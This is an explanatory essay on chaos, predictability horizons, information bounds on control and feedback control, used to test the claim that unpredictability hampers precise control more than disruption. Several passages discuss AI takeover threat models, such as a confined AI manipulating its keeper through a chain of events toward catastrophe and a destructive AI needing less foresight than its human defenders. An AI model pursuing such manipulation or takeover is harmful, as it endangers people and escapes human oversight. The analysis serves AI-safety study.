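# Whether unpredictability hampers precise control more than disruption

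## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

A claim that comes up in debates about dangerous AI holds that unpredictability severely hampers an agent that needs one particular outcome but barely hinders an agent that would settle for any of a great many. In some systems, the future is unpredictable because small errors in what an observer knows about the present grow until they make the forecast useless. In others, the observer knows the present exactly but lacks the computing power to work out what follows.

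Scattering a crowd in a concert hall takes less foresight than sending one person in it to a particular seat. Someone can scatter the crowd by setting off the fire alarm, without knowing who will run where or which door will jam. To use the same alarm to send a particular stranger to seat 14 in row F, they would have to predict all of that. An usher walking beside the stranger wouldn't need to, because the usher could correct the stranger's path along the way, which is why so much of the dispute is about this kind of correction.

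### Chaos and the predictability horizon

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that detailed forecasts fail after a finite time. This can happen even when the system's laws leave nothing to chance. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in the universe and could compute the whole future from them. Real observers always measure with some error. *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, credits Henri Poincaré with recognizing that long forecasts are therefore possible only where the laws of motion do not amplify that error too quickly.

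Three quantities fix how long a forecast lasts. Let δ be the error in measuring the starting state, Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ the growth rate, which mathematicians call the largest Lyapunov exponent. While the error ε is small, it grows in proportion to its own size:

dε/dt = λε, and therefore ε(t) = δ exp(λt).

The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ. Setting δ exp(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

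T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

A chaotic system stays within a bounded region, so the forecast error cannot grow forever. Once the error is as large as the ordinary spread of the system's states, the forecast is no more useful than long-run statistics, such as the average weather for the date. The time this takes is called the predictability horizon.

The horizon is very hard to extend because it grows only with the logarithm of accuracy. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from almost identical starting states. From the third day on, the gap between the forecasts doubled about once a day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day. At that rate, if every weather instrument on Earth became a thousand times more accurate, the horizon would lengthen by ln(1000)/λ ≈ 6.9/0.69 = 10 days, because a thousandfold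 increase in error takes about ten doublings. The gain would be the same whether the old horizon was a week or a year, and a second thousandfold improvement would add only ten more days.

Better instruments would gain more time if errors grew more slowly. The two-week limit on weather forecasts goes back to 1966 work by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days. At that rate, the same instruments would add fifty days. The tolerance Δ is inside the same logarithm as δ, so accepting a wider range of outcomes helps only a little, until the range is so wide that almost any state will do.

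The formula assumes that errors grow at one steady rate, and meteorologists disagree about how well this describes the real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what specialists call the "real" butterfly effect. Air moves on many scales at once, and the smallest errors grow fastest, then spread to larger scales until they affect whole weather systems. In ICON, a physics-based forecasting model, the tiniest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. When errors grow this way, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there is a limit to how far ahead forecasts can reach. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 calculation that cutting present starting errors tenfold would extend mid-latitude forecasts to only about 15 days.

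Their own result points the other way. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and in a subset optimised over a longer period, the forecasts still had some skill at day 33. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustment uses the later weather as input. The adjusted states also reduced the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, but by 21 percent at most, on day four. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state and got a similar improvement. Some of the original gain therefore probably came from compensating for faults in GraphCast rather than from a more accurate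 starting state.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that AI weather models learn from data too coarse to contain small, fast motions, so their errors grow more slowly than those of physics-based models. When the team replaced the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time with the one-hour version, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Researchers still disagree about how far ahead large-scale weather can be predicted, with some putting the limit at two weeks and others at more than a month. Even if the longer limit is right, and errors double once a day, extending forecasts from one month to three would require measurements about 10¹⁸ times more accurate.

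### Intractability

A problem is intractable when it is solvable in principle but needs more computation than any realistic agent has. Chess is an example. Both players see the whole position, and the rules contain no chance, so there is no measurement error to grow. But nobody can compute how a perfectly played game would end, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move.

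Intractability and chaos call for different remedies. More computing power or a better method helps with an intractable problem, sometimes greatly, and an approximate answer may be good enough to win. Neither helps much against chaos once the accuracy of the measurements limits the forecast. Extending a forecast by the time it takes an error to double requires one more binary digit of accuracy in each starting value. A computer can easily store and process thirty extra binary digits per value, but there is no realistic hope of measuring something like the air that accurately.

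AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses games to make a similar division in its page *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess they fall well short of the best possible play, and machines have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball nobody, however clever, can plan past a few bounces, though critics dispute that this limits how skilled a player can be.

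Real situations usually mix the two obstacles and add others. Boffetta and colleagues list imperfect knowledge of the governing laws and the volume of data needed to describe a large body, which they distinguish from chaos. A general planning a campaign faces all of these at once. The distinction between intractability and chaos still matters for any argument about AI, because an agent with vastly more computing power than its opponents would have an advantage on intractable problems that it would mostly lack on chaotic ones.

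### Wide and narrow goals, reached or maintained

A goal's target set is all the outcomes that would satisfy it. A goal is narrow if its target set is a small share of the possible outcomes, and wide if it is a large share. For example, "the stranger sits in F14" is narrow, while "the crowd is no longer in its seats" is wide, since the people could be on the stairs, in the street or at home.

Goals also differ in duration. A reach goal requires the system to enter the target set only once, while a maintain goal requires it to stay there. A photographer who wants the whole audience looking at the camera has a narrow reach goal, since they need to be looking for only an instant. A conductor who wants silence through a forty-minute symphony has a maintain goal, which fails if a single phone rings. Width and duration vary independently. For example, keeping the audience off the stage all evening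 is a maintain goal, but a wide one, because nearly every arrangement of the audience satisfies it.

Neither property depends on whether intentions are good or bad. The definitions also do not determine how hard a goal is to achieve. For example, most places in a room lie outside a given bowl, but a light tap will not move a marble from the bottom of the bowl to any of them.

### Three statements in one

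The claim that unpredictability hampers precise control more than disruption, as people apply it to AI, combines three statements:

1. Unpredictability costs narrow goals more than wide ones.
2. Destructive goals are wide and protective goals are narrow.
3. AI attackers therefore lose less to unpredictability than the humans who oppose them.

Each of these ideas can be false even if the others are true. The idea that unpredictability hampers narrow goals more than wide ones is about control, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone intends harm. A thermostat keeps a room within a degree of its setting without forecasting, by measuring the temperature and correcting it. Where such feedback is fast and easy to get, unpredictability may hamper a narrow goal very little. A wide goal may require a specific kind of push if the system tends to recover from all the others.

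Whether destructive agents have wide goals, which many different outcomes would satisfy, depends on what they want. A kidnapper wants the ransom paid and no arrest, which is a narrow goal. A city government that wants its people fed has a wide one, because it will accept thousands of different arrangements of shops and lorries. The pairing of destruction with wide goals and maintenance with narrow ones seems most reliable when an attacker wants only ruin and a defender must keep every part of a delicate machine running. Many conflicts don't fit that description, and an AI that meant to take control of a country and keep it would also have a goal of maintaining something.

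The conclusion about AI attackers needs more than the two premises. It also assumes that the attacker's goal is destructive and that its opponents are protecting something fragile. And it ignores differences in the two sides' abilities. If an AI's main advantage over people were better forecasting, unpredictability would remove that advantage, while its human opponents, who never forecast well, would lose less. An attacker with a goal that many outcomes would satisfy might still have the advantage, but showing this would require comparing the two sides' losses.

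### Where the idea comes from

People have long observed that breaking is quicker than making. When the French revolutionaries guillotined the chemist Antoine Lavoisier in 1794, the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange remarked that "it took them only an instant to cut off that head", and that France might not produce another like it in a century. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould built a general principle on this remark in *The Great Asymmetry* (1998). He wanted to explain why science so often figures in catastrophes without concluding that science is evil. He argued that complex systems can only arise step by step but can be destroyed in a tiny fraction of that time. A day of fire undid centuries of building in London, and one blow or shot finished off the moa, a New Zealand bird that had taken millions of years to evolve. In his account, science increases the damage that can be done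 in such a moment.

Gould's asymmetry concerns time and doesn't directly address foresight. Some of his cases do bear on it. The Great Fire of London, for example, required no foresight, because nobody planned it. But all his examples are cases where destruction succeeded. Many other fires in London went out, and we would need to count them to estimate how easily a careless spark destroys a city. Gould himself thought that kind acts outnumber cruel ones ten thousand to one, and that the rare cruel acts balance them because they are so much larger.

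The argument about forecasting comes from a separate source, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts by Heninger and Johnson (2023). They argue that chaos limits certain skills in ways that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics, would still have to take measurements, and quantum uncertainty alone guarantees an error for chaos to amplify. By the formula above, better measurement brings only logarithmic returns. They allow that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its details do not, but even the statistics can be unpredictable if they drift erratically or if the system can settle into several quite different patterns.

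AI Impacts argues against a kind of story about powerful AI. In the story, a machine confined to a computer says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because at least one event in the chain must pass through a chaotic system. People may be such systems. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports evidence of chaos in single neurons, small networks of neurons and sense organs, and estimates that a brain's chaotic activity can be predicted for less than a second. It also finds orderly behaviour at each of these scales, so the evidence doesn't support a general conclusion about how predictable people are. AI Impacts also discusses an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that extra intelligence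 matters less over longer time horizons.

AI Impacts qualifies its thesis in three ways. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and a controller can sometimes choose which chaotic pattern occurs. An anonymous reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, objects that the same reasoning would imply that people cannot plan successfully, which they do in the same chaotic world. This objection counts against the conclusion that a superintelligence could not outwit humanity. It is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim limits only in some domains and expect that performance well above human level is possible in many others.

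The story of the altered tone of voice is a case of precise control, in which a long chain of events is steered to one chosen end. AI Impacts does not ask whether its argument would be weaker against an AI that was content with any catastrophe. A reader drew this contrast in a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong. The reader wrote that the limits from chaos bear on what people can reasonably expect to aim an AI at, but do not constrain "the much wider space of things an ai might do if destructive". The reader gave no argument for the difference.

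## How the width of a goal sets the knowledge it needs

Once a forecast of a chaotic system has passed its predictability horizon, the forecaster knows only what share of its time the system spends in each region it can visit. Mathematicians call this distribution the natural measure. If the system spends a fifth of its time in some region, the chance of finding it there at a distant moment is one in five, and an agent that can choose only the starting state cannot change that chance. The chance of meeting a goal this way is small when the goal is narrow and grows as the goal widens.

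### An example with numbers

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

next x = 4x(1 − x).

Biologists have used rules of this form to model animal populations that grow when small and crash when crowded. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, and the values never settle down.

The map has an exact solution. If x is written as sin²θ, for an angle θ between 0 and π/2, then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, folding it back when it passes π/2, and any error in the angle doubles too. Repeated doubling and folding spreads the angles evenly, which means that the system spends equal time in equal ranges of angle. The share of time it spends between a and b is

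(2/π)(arcsin √b − arcsin √a).

For the interval from 0.50 to 0.51, the two angles are 0.7854 and 0.7954. Dividing their difference, 0.0100, by the full range of 1.5708 gives the interval a natural measure of 0.0064.

Suppose an agent can set the starting number with an error of 10⁻⁶ and must then leave the system alone. It wants the number to be between 0.50 and 0.51 at some chosen later step. The error takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings to reach the target's width of 0.01, so the agent can hit the target nearly every time for about 13 steps. After that, its chance of success roughly halves with each step, to about 0.3 after fifteen steps and 0.08 after seventeen. From about the twenty-first step on, the chance is 0.0064, and no choice of starting number improves it. If the agent instead wants the number to be anywhere outside the interval, its chance also starts near 1 but falls only to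 0.9936. Unpredictability therefore divides the chance of success by 157 for the narrow goal but lowers it by less than one percent for the wide one.

To hit the narrow target after n steps, the agent needs to know the starting number to about n + 6.6 binary digits. Narrowing the range to one hundredth takes 6.6 digits, and the other n are needed because each step doubles any error. The agent with the wide goal doesn't need to know the starting number if it accepts a failure rate of 0.64 percent.

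For an agent without a forecast, a goal is narrow when the system rarely visits the target set by itself, and the set's size is a poor guide to how often that happens. The interval from 0.99 to 1.00 is as long as the one from 0.50 to 0.51, but the system spends 6.4 percent of its time in the first, ten times as much as in the second. Similarly, a power grid has far more broken arrangements than working ones but spends most of its time in the working ones.

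The calculation also assumes that the system stays within bounds and that its long-run statistics stay constant. A growing economy meets neither condition, and Heninger and Johnson acknowledged that even a bounded system may drift.

The agent may also be able to change the rule. If it lowers the 4 in the logistic map to 3.83, the chaos gives way to a stable cycle. From almost any start, x ends up repeating three values, about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. The second lies inside the target, so the system is there on every third step. Changing this one constant raises the agent's chance of hitting the target at a distant moment from 0.6 percent to 33 percent, without the agent measuring x. The agent does need to know how the map behaves at different settings, but that is knowledge of the system's laws, which doesn't go out of date as knowledge of its state does. The result that the chance equals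 the natural measure whatever the agent does therefore holds only for agents that cannot change the rule and do not intervene again.

### Counting the difference in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to put such differences on one scale. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finds what share of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one divided by that share. A share of one half gives one bit, a share of one quarter gives two, and each further halving adds another bit.

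If we use the natural measure as the share, landing between 0.50 and 0.51 takes −log₂(0.0064) ≈ 7.3 bits, and landing anywhere else takes 0.009 bits. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so they are convenient for goals with several parts. Landing in the narrow interval in two independent copies of the map takes 14.6 bits, a probability of about one in 25,000.

The score depends on what the observer treats as the normal course of events. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several proposed measures, assumes a default distribution, the outcomes expected if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. For a chaotic system past its horizon, the natural measure is an obvious default. By that measure, an agent scores 4.0 bits for landing between 0.99 and 1.00. Scoring by the interval's length instead would give 6.6 bits, which is too high because the system goes there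 more often than the length implies. In the map with the constant 3.83, visiting the interval around 0.505 should score 1.6 bits.

A single success can also be luck. A number that lands in the narrow interval by chance counts for the same 7.3 bits as one that an agent steered there, so only repeated success shows that an agent is steering. The bits also don't measure effort. Knocking down a concrete dam takes a lot of explosive, but it may take very little selection among outcomes, since almost any large hole will do.

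### Reaching a target once and staying in it

So far the agent has had to hit its target at a chosen step, but many goals leave the time open. By Kac's lemma, if a system has a settled natural measure and eventually visits every region, the average number of steps between visits to a region is one divided by the region's measure. The logistic map therefore returns to the interval from 0.50 to 0.51 about once in 157 steps on average, without any guidance. An agent that needs only one visit has about a 96 percent chance of getting it within 500 steps, without knowing the starting number.

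A goal of keeping the number between 0.50 and 0.51 cannot be met for more than one step, because the rule sends every number in that interval to at least 0.9996. A longer stay is possible near 0.75, which the rule maps to itself. In an interval 0.01 wide around 0.75, the gap between x and 0.75 doubles at each step, so half of the numbers in the interval leave it each time. At a random moment, the chance that the number is in this interval and will remain there for ten more steps is about one in 140,000. Being in the interval takes about 7 bits of knowledge, and each further step there takes one more.

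Even a wide goal will probably be missed without intervention if it must hold for long enough. A guard who must keep the number out of the interval from 0.50 to 0.51 has a very wide goal, which the system satisfies 99.36 percent of the time by itself. But if the guard can only watch, the chance of getting through 157 steps without a visit is about 37 percent, and the chance of getting through a thousand is about 0.2 percent. An opponent who wants a single visit has a narrow goal, yet is almost certain to succeed within a thousand steps. Having many copies of the map has the same effect as waiting longer. With 157 independent copies, the chance that none is in the interval at a given moment is also about 37 percent.

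Destruction may therefore seem easier than protection partly because the two tasks differ in duration. An attacker often needs to succeed only once, at any time and in any of many places, while a defender must succeed always and everywhere. The attacker keeps this advantage when its target is narrow and the defender's is wide, but loses it if it must also hold what it has reached, or if the damage from one visit is slight and easily repaired.

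### What a measurement can add

An agent that watches the system and responds can beat these odds. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), found a limit on how much the watching can help. They measured uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of one bit, eight equally likely states have three bits, and a state that is known for certain has none. Bringing a system from a wide spread of possible states into a narrow one means lowering its entropy. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

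ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

The left side is the amount by which a controller with a sensor lowers the entropy. The first term on the right is the most that any controller could lower it by open-loop control, which means acting without observing the state. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's action C, which is the average amount by which learning the action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the state. Each bit the controller gathers therefore allows it to lower the entropy by at most one bit beyond what open-loop control could achieve.

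*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a later proof of the bound that groups occasions by the action the controller picks. Within each group the controller does the same thing every time, as a blind controller might, so it can lower the group's entropy by no more than the open-loop maximum. Sorting the occasions into groups lowers the average uncertainty by I(X;C). Recombining the groups can only raise the entropy or leave it unchanged. Adding these contributions gives the bound.

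The open-loop maximum has to cover every possible spread of starting states, including spreads that the controller never meets. *Proof Explained*, an online walk-through of the theorem, shows why with a guessing game. A computer holds a string of five binary digits. If the player enters the same string, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs one of the other 31 strings at random. When the string is partly uncertain, a blind player will usually guess wrong and raise the entropy, so the blind maximum for that spread can be negative. A player who sees the whole string can remove all the uncertainty, which would break the bound if it used the blind maximum for that spread alone. The maximum over all spreads is zero, reached when the string is certain and the blind player happens to enter it.

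The bound gives the minimum information a controller must have used, and the true amount can be much larger. *Proof Explained* changes the game so that a wrong guess leaves the string as it was. Blind play can then remove at most one bit of entropy. A player who sees four of the five digits can lower the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. An observer could infer from this only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually had four.

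#### A system with one bit

The simplest case in Touchette and Lloyd is a switch that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which a controller can only flip or leave alone. Suppose the controller wants it at 0. Without a sensor, the most entropy it can remove (the open-loop maximum) is zero, because flipping an unknown bit gives another unknown bit. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the switch when it reads 1 and leaves it when it reads 0. The switch is then certain to end at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

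A sensor that gives the wrong reading 11 percent of the time supplies half a bit, by the formula that Touchette and Lloyd give for noisy sensors:

1 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.50.

A controller that follows this sensor leaves the switch at 0 in 89 percent of cases, and half a bit of entropy remains. Raising reliability from 50 to 89 percent takes as much information as raising it from 89 to 100 percent.

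A second reading from the poor sensor adds less information than the first. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) explains that repeated feedback lowers the entropy only through new information. If the sensor repeats its mistakes, a second reading adds nothing. If the errors are independent, the two readings together provide 0.71 bits, because the second partly repeats what the first revealed.

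An agent can scramble the switch without a sensor by tossing a coin and flipping the switch on heads, which leaves 0 and 1 equally likely whatever the state was before. The claim about narrow and wide goals holds exactly here, because setting the switch reliably takes one bit of information and scrambling it takes none.

But the result depends on what the controller can do. If it has a reset button that sends the switch to 0 from either state, the open-loop maximum rises to one bit, and the controller can reach its narrow target every time without measuring the switch's state. Touchette and Lloyd note that their example requires information only because flipping never merges two states into one. Many real systems have something like a reset button. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and nobody needs to see where it landed. A goal therefore requires knowledge only if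 its target is narrow and no available action brings the system there from every starting state.

#### Holding a state

The bound covers a single action, but a maintain goal requires information for as long as it lasts. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the controller must take in information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if the control stopped.

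One of the paper's examples is a switch that flips by itself at random, once a second on average. Keeping it at 0 for 70 percent of the time requires at least 0.49 bits of information per second. The paper's formula gives a minimum of 6.5 bits per second for 99 percent and 9.9 for 99.9 percent. Letting the switch spend half its time in each state requires no information.

A small particle in a trap shows the effect of width more directly. The trap pulls the particle towards the centre like a spring, while random collisions push it about. Without control, the particle's position has a natural variance. Holding it to a fifth of that variance requires at least 5.8 bits of information in the time the trap takes to pull the particle most of the way back to the centre, and holding it to a tenth requires at least 13. The best way to get a variance five times the natural one is to shake the particle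 at random, which requires no information.

This strongly supports the idea that unpredictability hampers narrow goals more than wide ones, because it is a theorem that covers a broad class of noisy systems. However, it applies to steady states, and Leighton and colleagues leave the problem of moving a system to a target within a limited time for later work. The theorem also concerns only information, though shaking a particle still takes energy.

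Touchette and Lloyd found a similar requirement for chaotic systems. If every available action lets errors at least double at each step, a controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep the system within a fixed interval. In practice, it must measure the state to within half the width of that interval. An agent that measures only once, at the start, must gather all the information then. To place the state in an interval 0.01 wide after a thousand steps, it would need to know the starting state to within about 10⁻³⁰³. A controller that measures at every step gathers roughly the same thousand bits in total, but only one at a time, so a cheap instrument is precise enough for each reading.

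### From disorder to harm

All these results concern entropy, while the claim about AI concerns harm. Entropy doesn't measure whether an outcome is good or bad. A controller that drives the switch to 1 with certainty lowers the entropy just as much as one that drives it to 0, even if 1 means disaster. So the results don't show that protectors need information and destroyers don't, as they would if protecting meant lowering entropy and destroying meant raising it. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control, and say explicitly that it is not sufficient.

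People sometimes want disorder. Casinos pay for machines that shuffle cards, and a lottery would have to close if its numbers became predictable. Damage can also leave things more orderly. A hard frost that kills every plant in a greenhouse leaves the building colder and less changeable, and a censor who reduces a country's newspapers to one daily text removes a great deal of variety.

Some terrible outcomes are also narrow. Overwriting a company's payroll file with random digits ruins it without any knowledge of its contents, but altering the file so that a thief receives an extra salary each month and no accountant notices takes a good deal of knowledge. A random change to a virus is more likely to weaken it than to make it spread faster, so relatively few changes would serve someone who wants a worse virus. For goals like these, the results of Touchette and Lloyd and of Leighton and colleagues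 work against the attacker, who must either gather the information or find an action that leads to the harmful state from whatever state the system is in.

An attacker may also get the information it needs from the defender's own work. If the one-bit switch is in an unknown state, an agent needs a sensor whether it wants the switch at 1 or at 0. But if a defender is holding the switch at 0, the defender has already removed that uncertainty, and the attacker can flip the switch without a sensor and be certain of getting 1, the only wrong state. With a thousand switches held at 0, flipping switches without a sensor still reliably produces a wrong pattern. It can even produce one particular wrong pattern if the attacker knows which switches to flip and the defender does not flip them back.

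## Keeping a chaotic system within bounds by feedback

A defender who checks the switches and flips them back is using feedback control, which is the main reason to doubt that unpredictability makes precise control impossible. An agent that keeps measuring and correcting only has to forecast what will happen until its next correction takes effect. Much of the debate about what this means for powerful AI has focused on the example of pinball.

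### The pinball dispute

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) reduces the game to a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks of radius R, separated by gaps of length L. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance db apart. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at slightly different angles. If θ is the angle at which the first ball strikes, the difference is dθ = db/(R cos θ). A bounce turns each ball by 2θ, so the two paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

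2L dθ = (2L/R)(db/cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

With disks of radius R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, any error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can place a ball more accurately than an atom's width, so nobody can plan more than twelve bounces ahead. Heninger concluded that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy for doing consistently well.

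Critics accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. Heninger himself describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the table, so the limit on forecasting its path there has little effect on their scores. Some critics claim the best players can keep a ball going for days, but they cite no record of it. Heninger finds this style of play boring and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

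The two sides are describing different games. In Heninger's simplified version, the player launches the ball and cannot touch it again while it is among the disks. This is open-loop control, and the limit of twelve bounces applies to any player, however intelligent. On a real table, the player acts again each time the ball comes down to the flippers. Heninger's calculation puts a limit on what a player can achieve with the launch alone, but it is little help in estimating how high a player can score.

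### How soon the next correction must come

Suppose the player can also move the ball while it is among the disks, perhaps with a magnet under the table, and wants it to bounce back and forth between two of them. A camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm, and the player can tolerate a deviation of 1 cm from the intended path. The error grows to 0.5 mm after one bounce, 2.5 mm after two and 12.5 mm after three. The number of bounces before it reaches the limit is

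n = ln(1 cm/0.1 mm)/ln 5 = ln(100)/ln 5 ≈ 2.9.

This is the formula for the predictability horizon, with the number of bounces in place of time. The player has to correct the ball after every second bounce, and can then keep it on its path indefinitely without ever predicting more than two bounces ahead.

Critics of the pinball argument point out that speed, forecast quality and force can substitute for one another. A camera a million times better, accurate to the width of an atom, would lengthen the interval between corrections only from 2.9 bounces to 11.4. A player quick enough to correct at every bounce could use a much worse camera, with an error of 2 mm. Correcting sooner also takes less force, because a deviation that needs a push of 0.5 mm after one bounce needs a push of 2.5 mm after two.

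Engineers often keep an unpredictable system within bounds by reacting to it quickly. In a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnets, the plasma can escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple controllers prevent this by adjusting the magnets even faster. Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. A high-speed camera detects the shape the opponent's hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning shape before a person can notice the delay, so it doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice.

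Sometimes a fast enough push can control a system without any measurement. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if a motor with no sensor shakes its pivot up and down rapidly. The shaking changes the law that the pendulum follows, just as changing the parameter from 4 to 3.83 does in the logistic map.

### How much information it takes to hold on

Let x be the ball's deviation from its path, a the factor by which deviations grow at each step, and u the correction. Then

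next x = ax + u.

If |a| is greater than 1, the deviation grows unless the controller acts. By the data-rate theorem, a controller can keep x within bounds only if it receives, on average, more than log₂|a| bits of information about x per step. Any rate above this is enough if the controller uses the information well.

To see why, suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width W. A message of R bits can distinguish 2ᴿ cases, so at best it narrows the interval to W/2ᴿ. The next step stretches the interval by a factor of |a|. The correction slides the interval along but cannot shrink it. If outside disturbances add an uncertainty of d at each step, then

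next W = |a|W/2ᴿ + d.

When 2ᴿ is smaller than |a|, the uncertainty grows without limit, whatever the controller does. When 2ᴿ is larger, the uncertainty settles at d/(1 − |a|/2ᴿ).

For pinball, a is 5 and the minimum is log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce. With two bits, the uncertainty grows by a quarter with each bounce. With three bits it settles at 2.7d, and with five at 1.2d. No sensor can reduce the uncertainty below d, because each disturbance arrives after the measurement.

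Letting the ball go takes no information. If |a| is less than 1, holding it takes none either, because deviations shrink by themselves. For unstable systems, the theorem therefore supports the same conclusion as the earlier bounds on information, but it also shows how little information control can require. Three bits per bounce are enough to identify which of eight equal segments the ball is in. The required rate depends on how fast errors grow, and the target's width hardly matters unless the target is nearly as narrow as the disturbances. If the disturbances are negligible, halving the target's width requires one extra bit once, and the rate afterward is the same as before.

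### Steering with small pushes

A chaotic system amplifies an agent's pushes as well as its errors. Without feedback, an agent trying to get the logistic map's value, x, between 0.50 and 0.51 at a distant step has a 0.64 percent chance. Now suppose the agent can measure x ten steps before then and move it by up to 0.001. A difference of that size grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, so some value within reach almost always leads to the target. If the agent measures and moves x with an error of 10⁻⁶, that error grows only to about 0.001, a tenth of the target's width. The agent will then hit the target nearly every time, however distant the step was at the start, because it can ignore everything before the last ten steps.

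Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a way to hold a chaotic system in place with small pushes in 1990. It relies on the fact that a chaotic system contains endlessly many unstable states and cycles, which it would follow forever if it ever landed on one exactly. In the logistic map, the method works as follows:

1. The agent watches the system and finds an unstable state that it sometimes passes near. One is 0.75, which the rule maps to itself.
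2. It measures how deviations grow there. A small deviation e from 0.75 becomes about −2e at the next step.
3. It finds a constant that it can adjust and measures the effect. Raising the 4 in the rule by a small amount p adds about 0.1875p to the next number.
4. It waits. If the agent can adjust the constant by at most 0.05, it can cancel only deviations smaller than 0.0047. The system comes that close to 0.75 about once in 145 steps.
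5. When the system does, the agent sets p to 2e/0.1875, or about 10.7e, so that the two effects cancel. It then repeats this at every step.

Suppose x arrives at 0.753. The agent raises the constant from 4 to 4.032, and the next number is 0.7499 instead of 0.7440. The following adjustment is less than 0.001. From then on, the agent only has to cancel new disturbances. If one of them pushes x too far away to correct, the agent only has to wait about 145 more steps. In systems with several variables, the agent needs to cancel only enough of the deviation to put the state on a path that leads back to the target by itself.

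Chaos can reduce the effort that precise control takes. Salles, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised neural network for dynamics control under chaotic regime* that changing the future of a chaotic system should take very little energy, while other kinds of system may need a great deal. For example, a person has to keep pushing a marble to hold it halfway up the side of a bowl, but an agent can hold a chaotic system to some very narrow targets with almost no force.

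But the agent can choose only among states and cycles that the system already contains. No small adjustment will keep x between 0.50 and 0.51 for two steps in a row. At best, the agent can steer x onto a cycle that passes through the interval, and the shortest such cycle does so every seventh step.

### Holding out against a stronger push

Some chaotic systems can leave their bounds and never return. For example, suppose a ball moves along a track marked from 0 to 18. At each step, it jumps to a position equal to three times its distance from the nearer end. From 2 it goes to 6, and from 17 to 3. From any position between 6 and 12, it jumps past 18 and is lost. If it starts at a random position and nobody interferes, it has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting ten steps.

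Now suppose that after each jump an opponent shoves the ball by up to 3 in either direction, and a controller then moves it by at most 2. The controller can keep the ball on the track forever by returning it each time to one of four positions, 1, 5, 13 or 17. From 1 or 17 the ball jumps to 3, and the shove leaves it between 0 and 6, where every point is within 2 of 1 or 5. From 5 or 13 the ball jumps to 15, and the shove leaves it between 12 and 18, where every point is within 2 of 13 or 17.

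Mathematicians call this partial control because the controller keeps the system away from the exit without determining its path. The controller succeeds with two thirds of the opponent's strength because it accepts more than one outcome. To hold the ball at 13.5, which the rule maps to itself, it would need to match the opponent's full strength. So a wide goal helps the side trying to preserve something, even against a stronger opponent whose only aim is to cause a loss.

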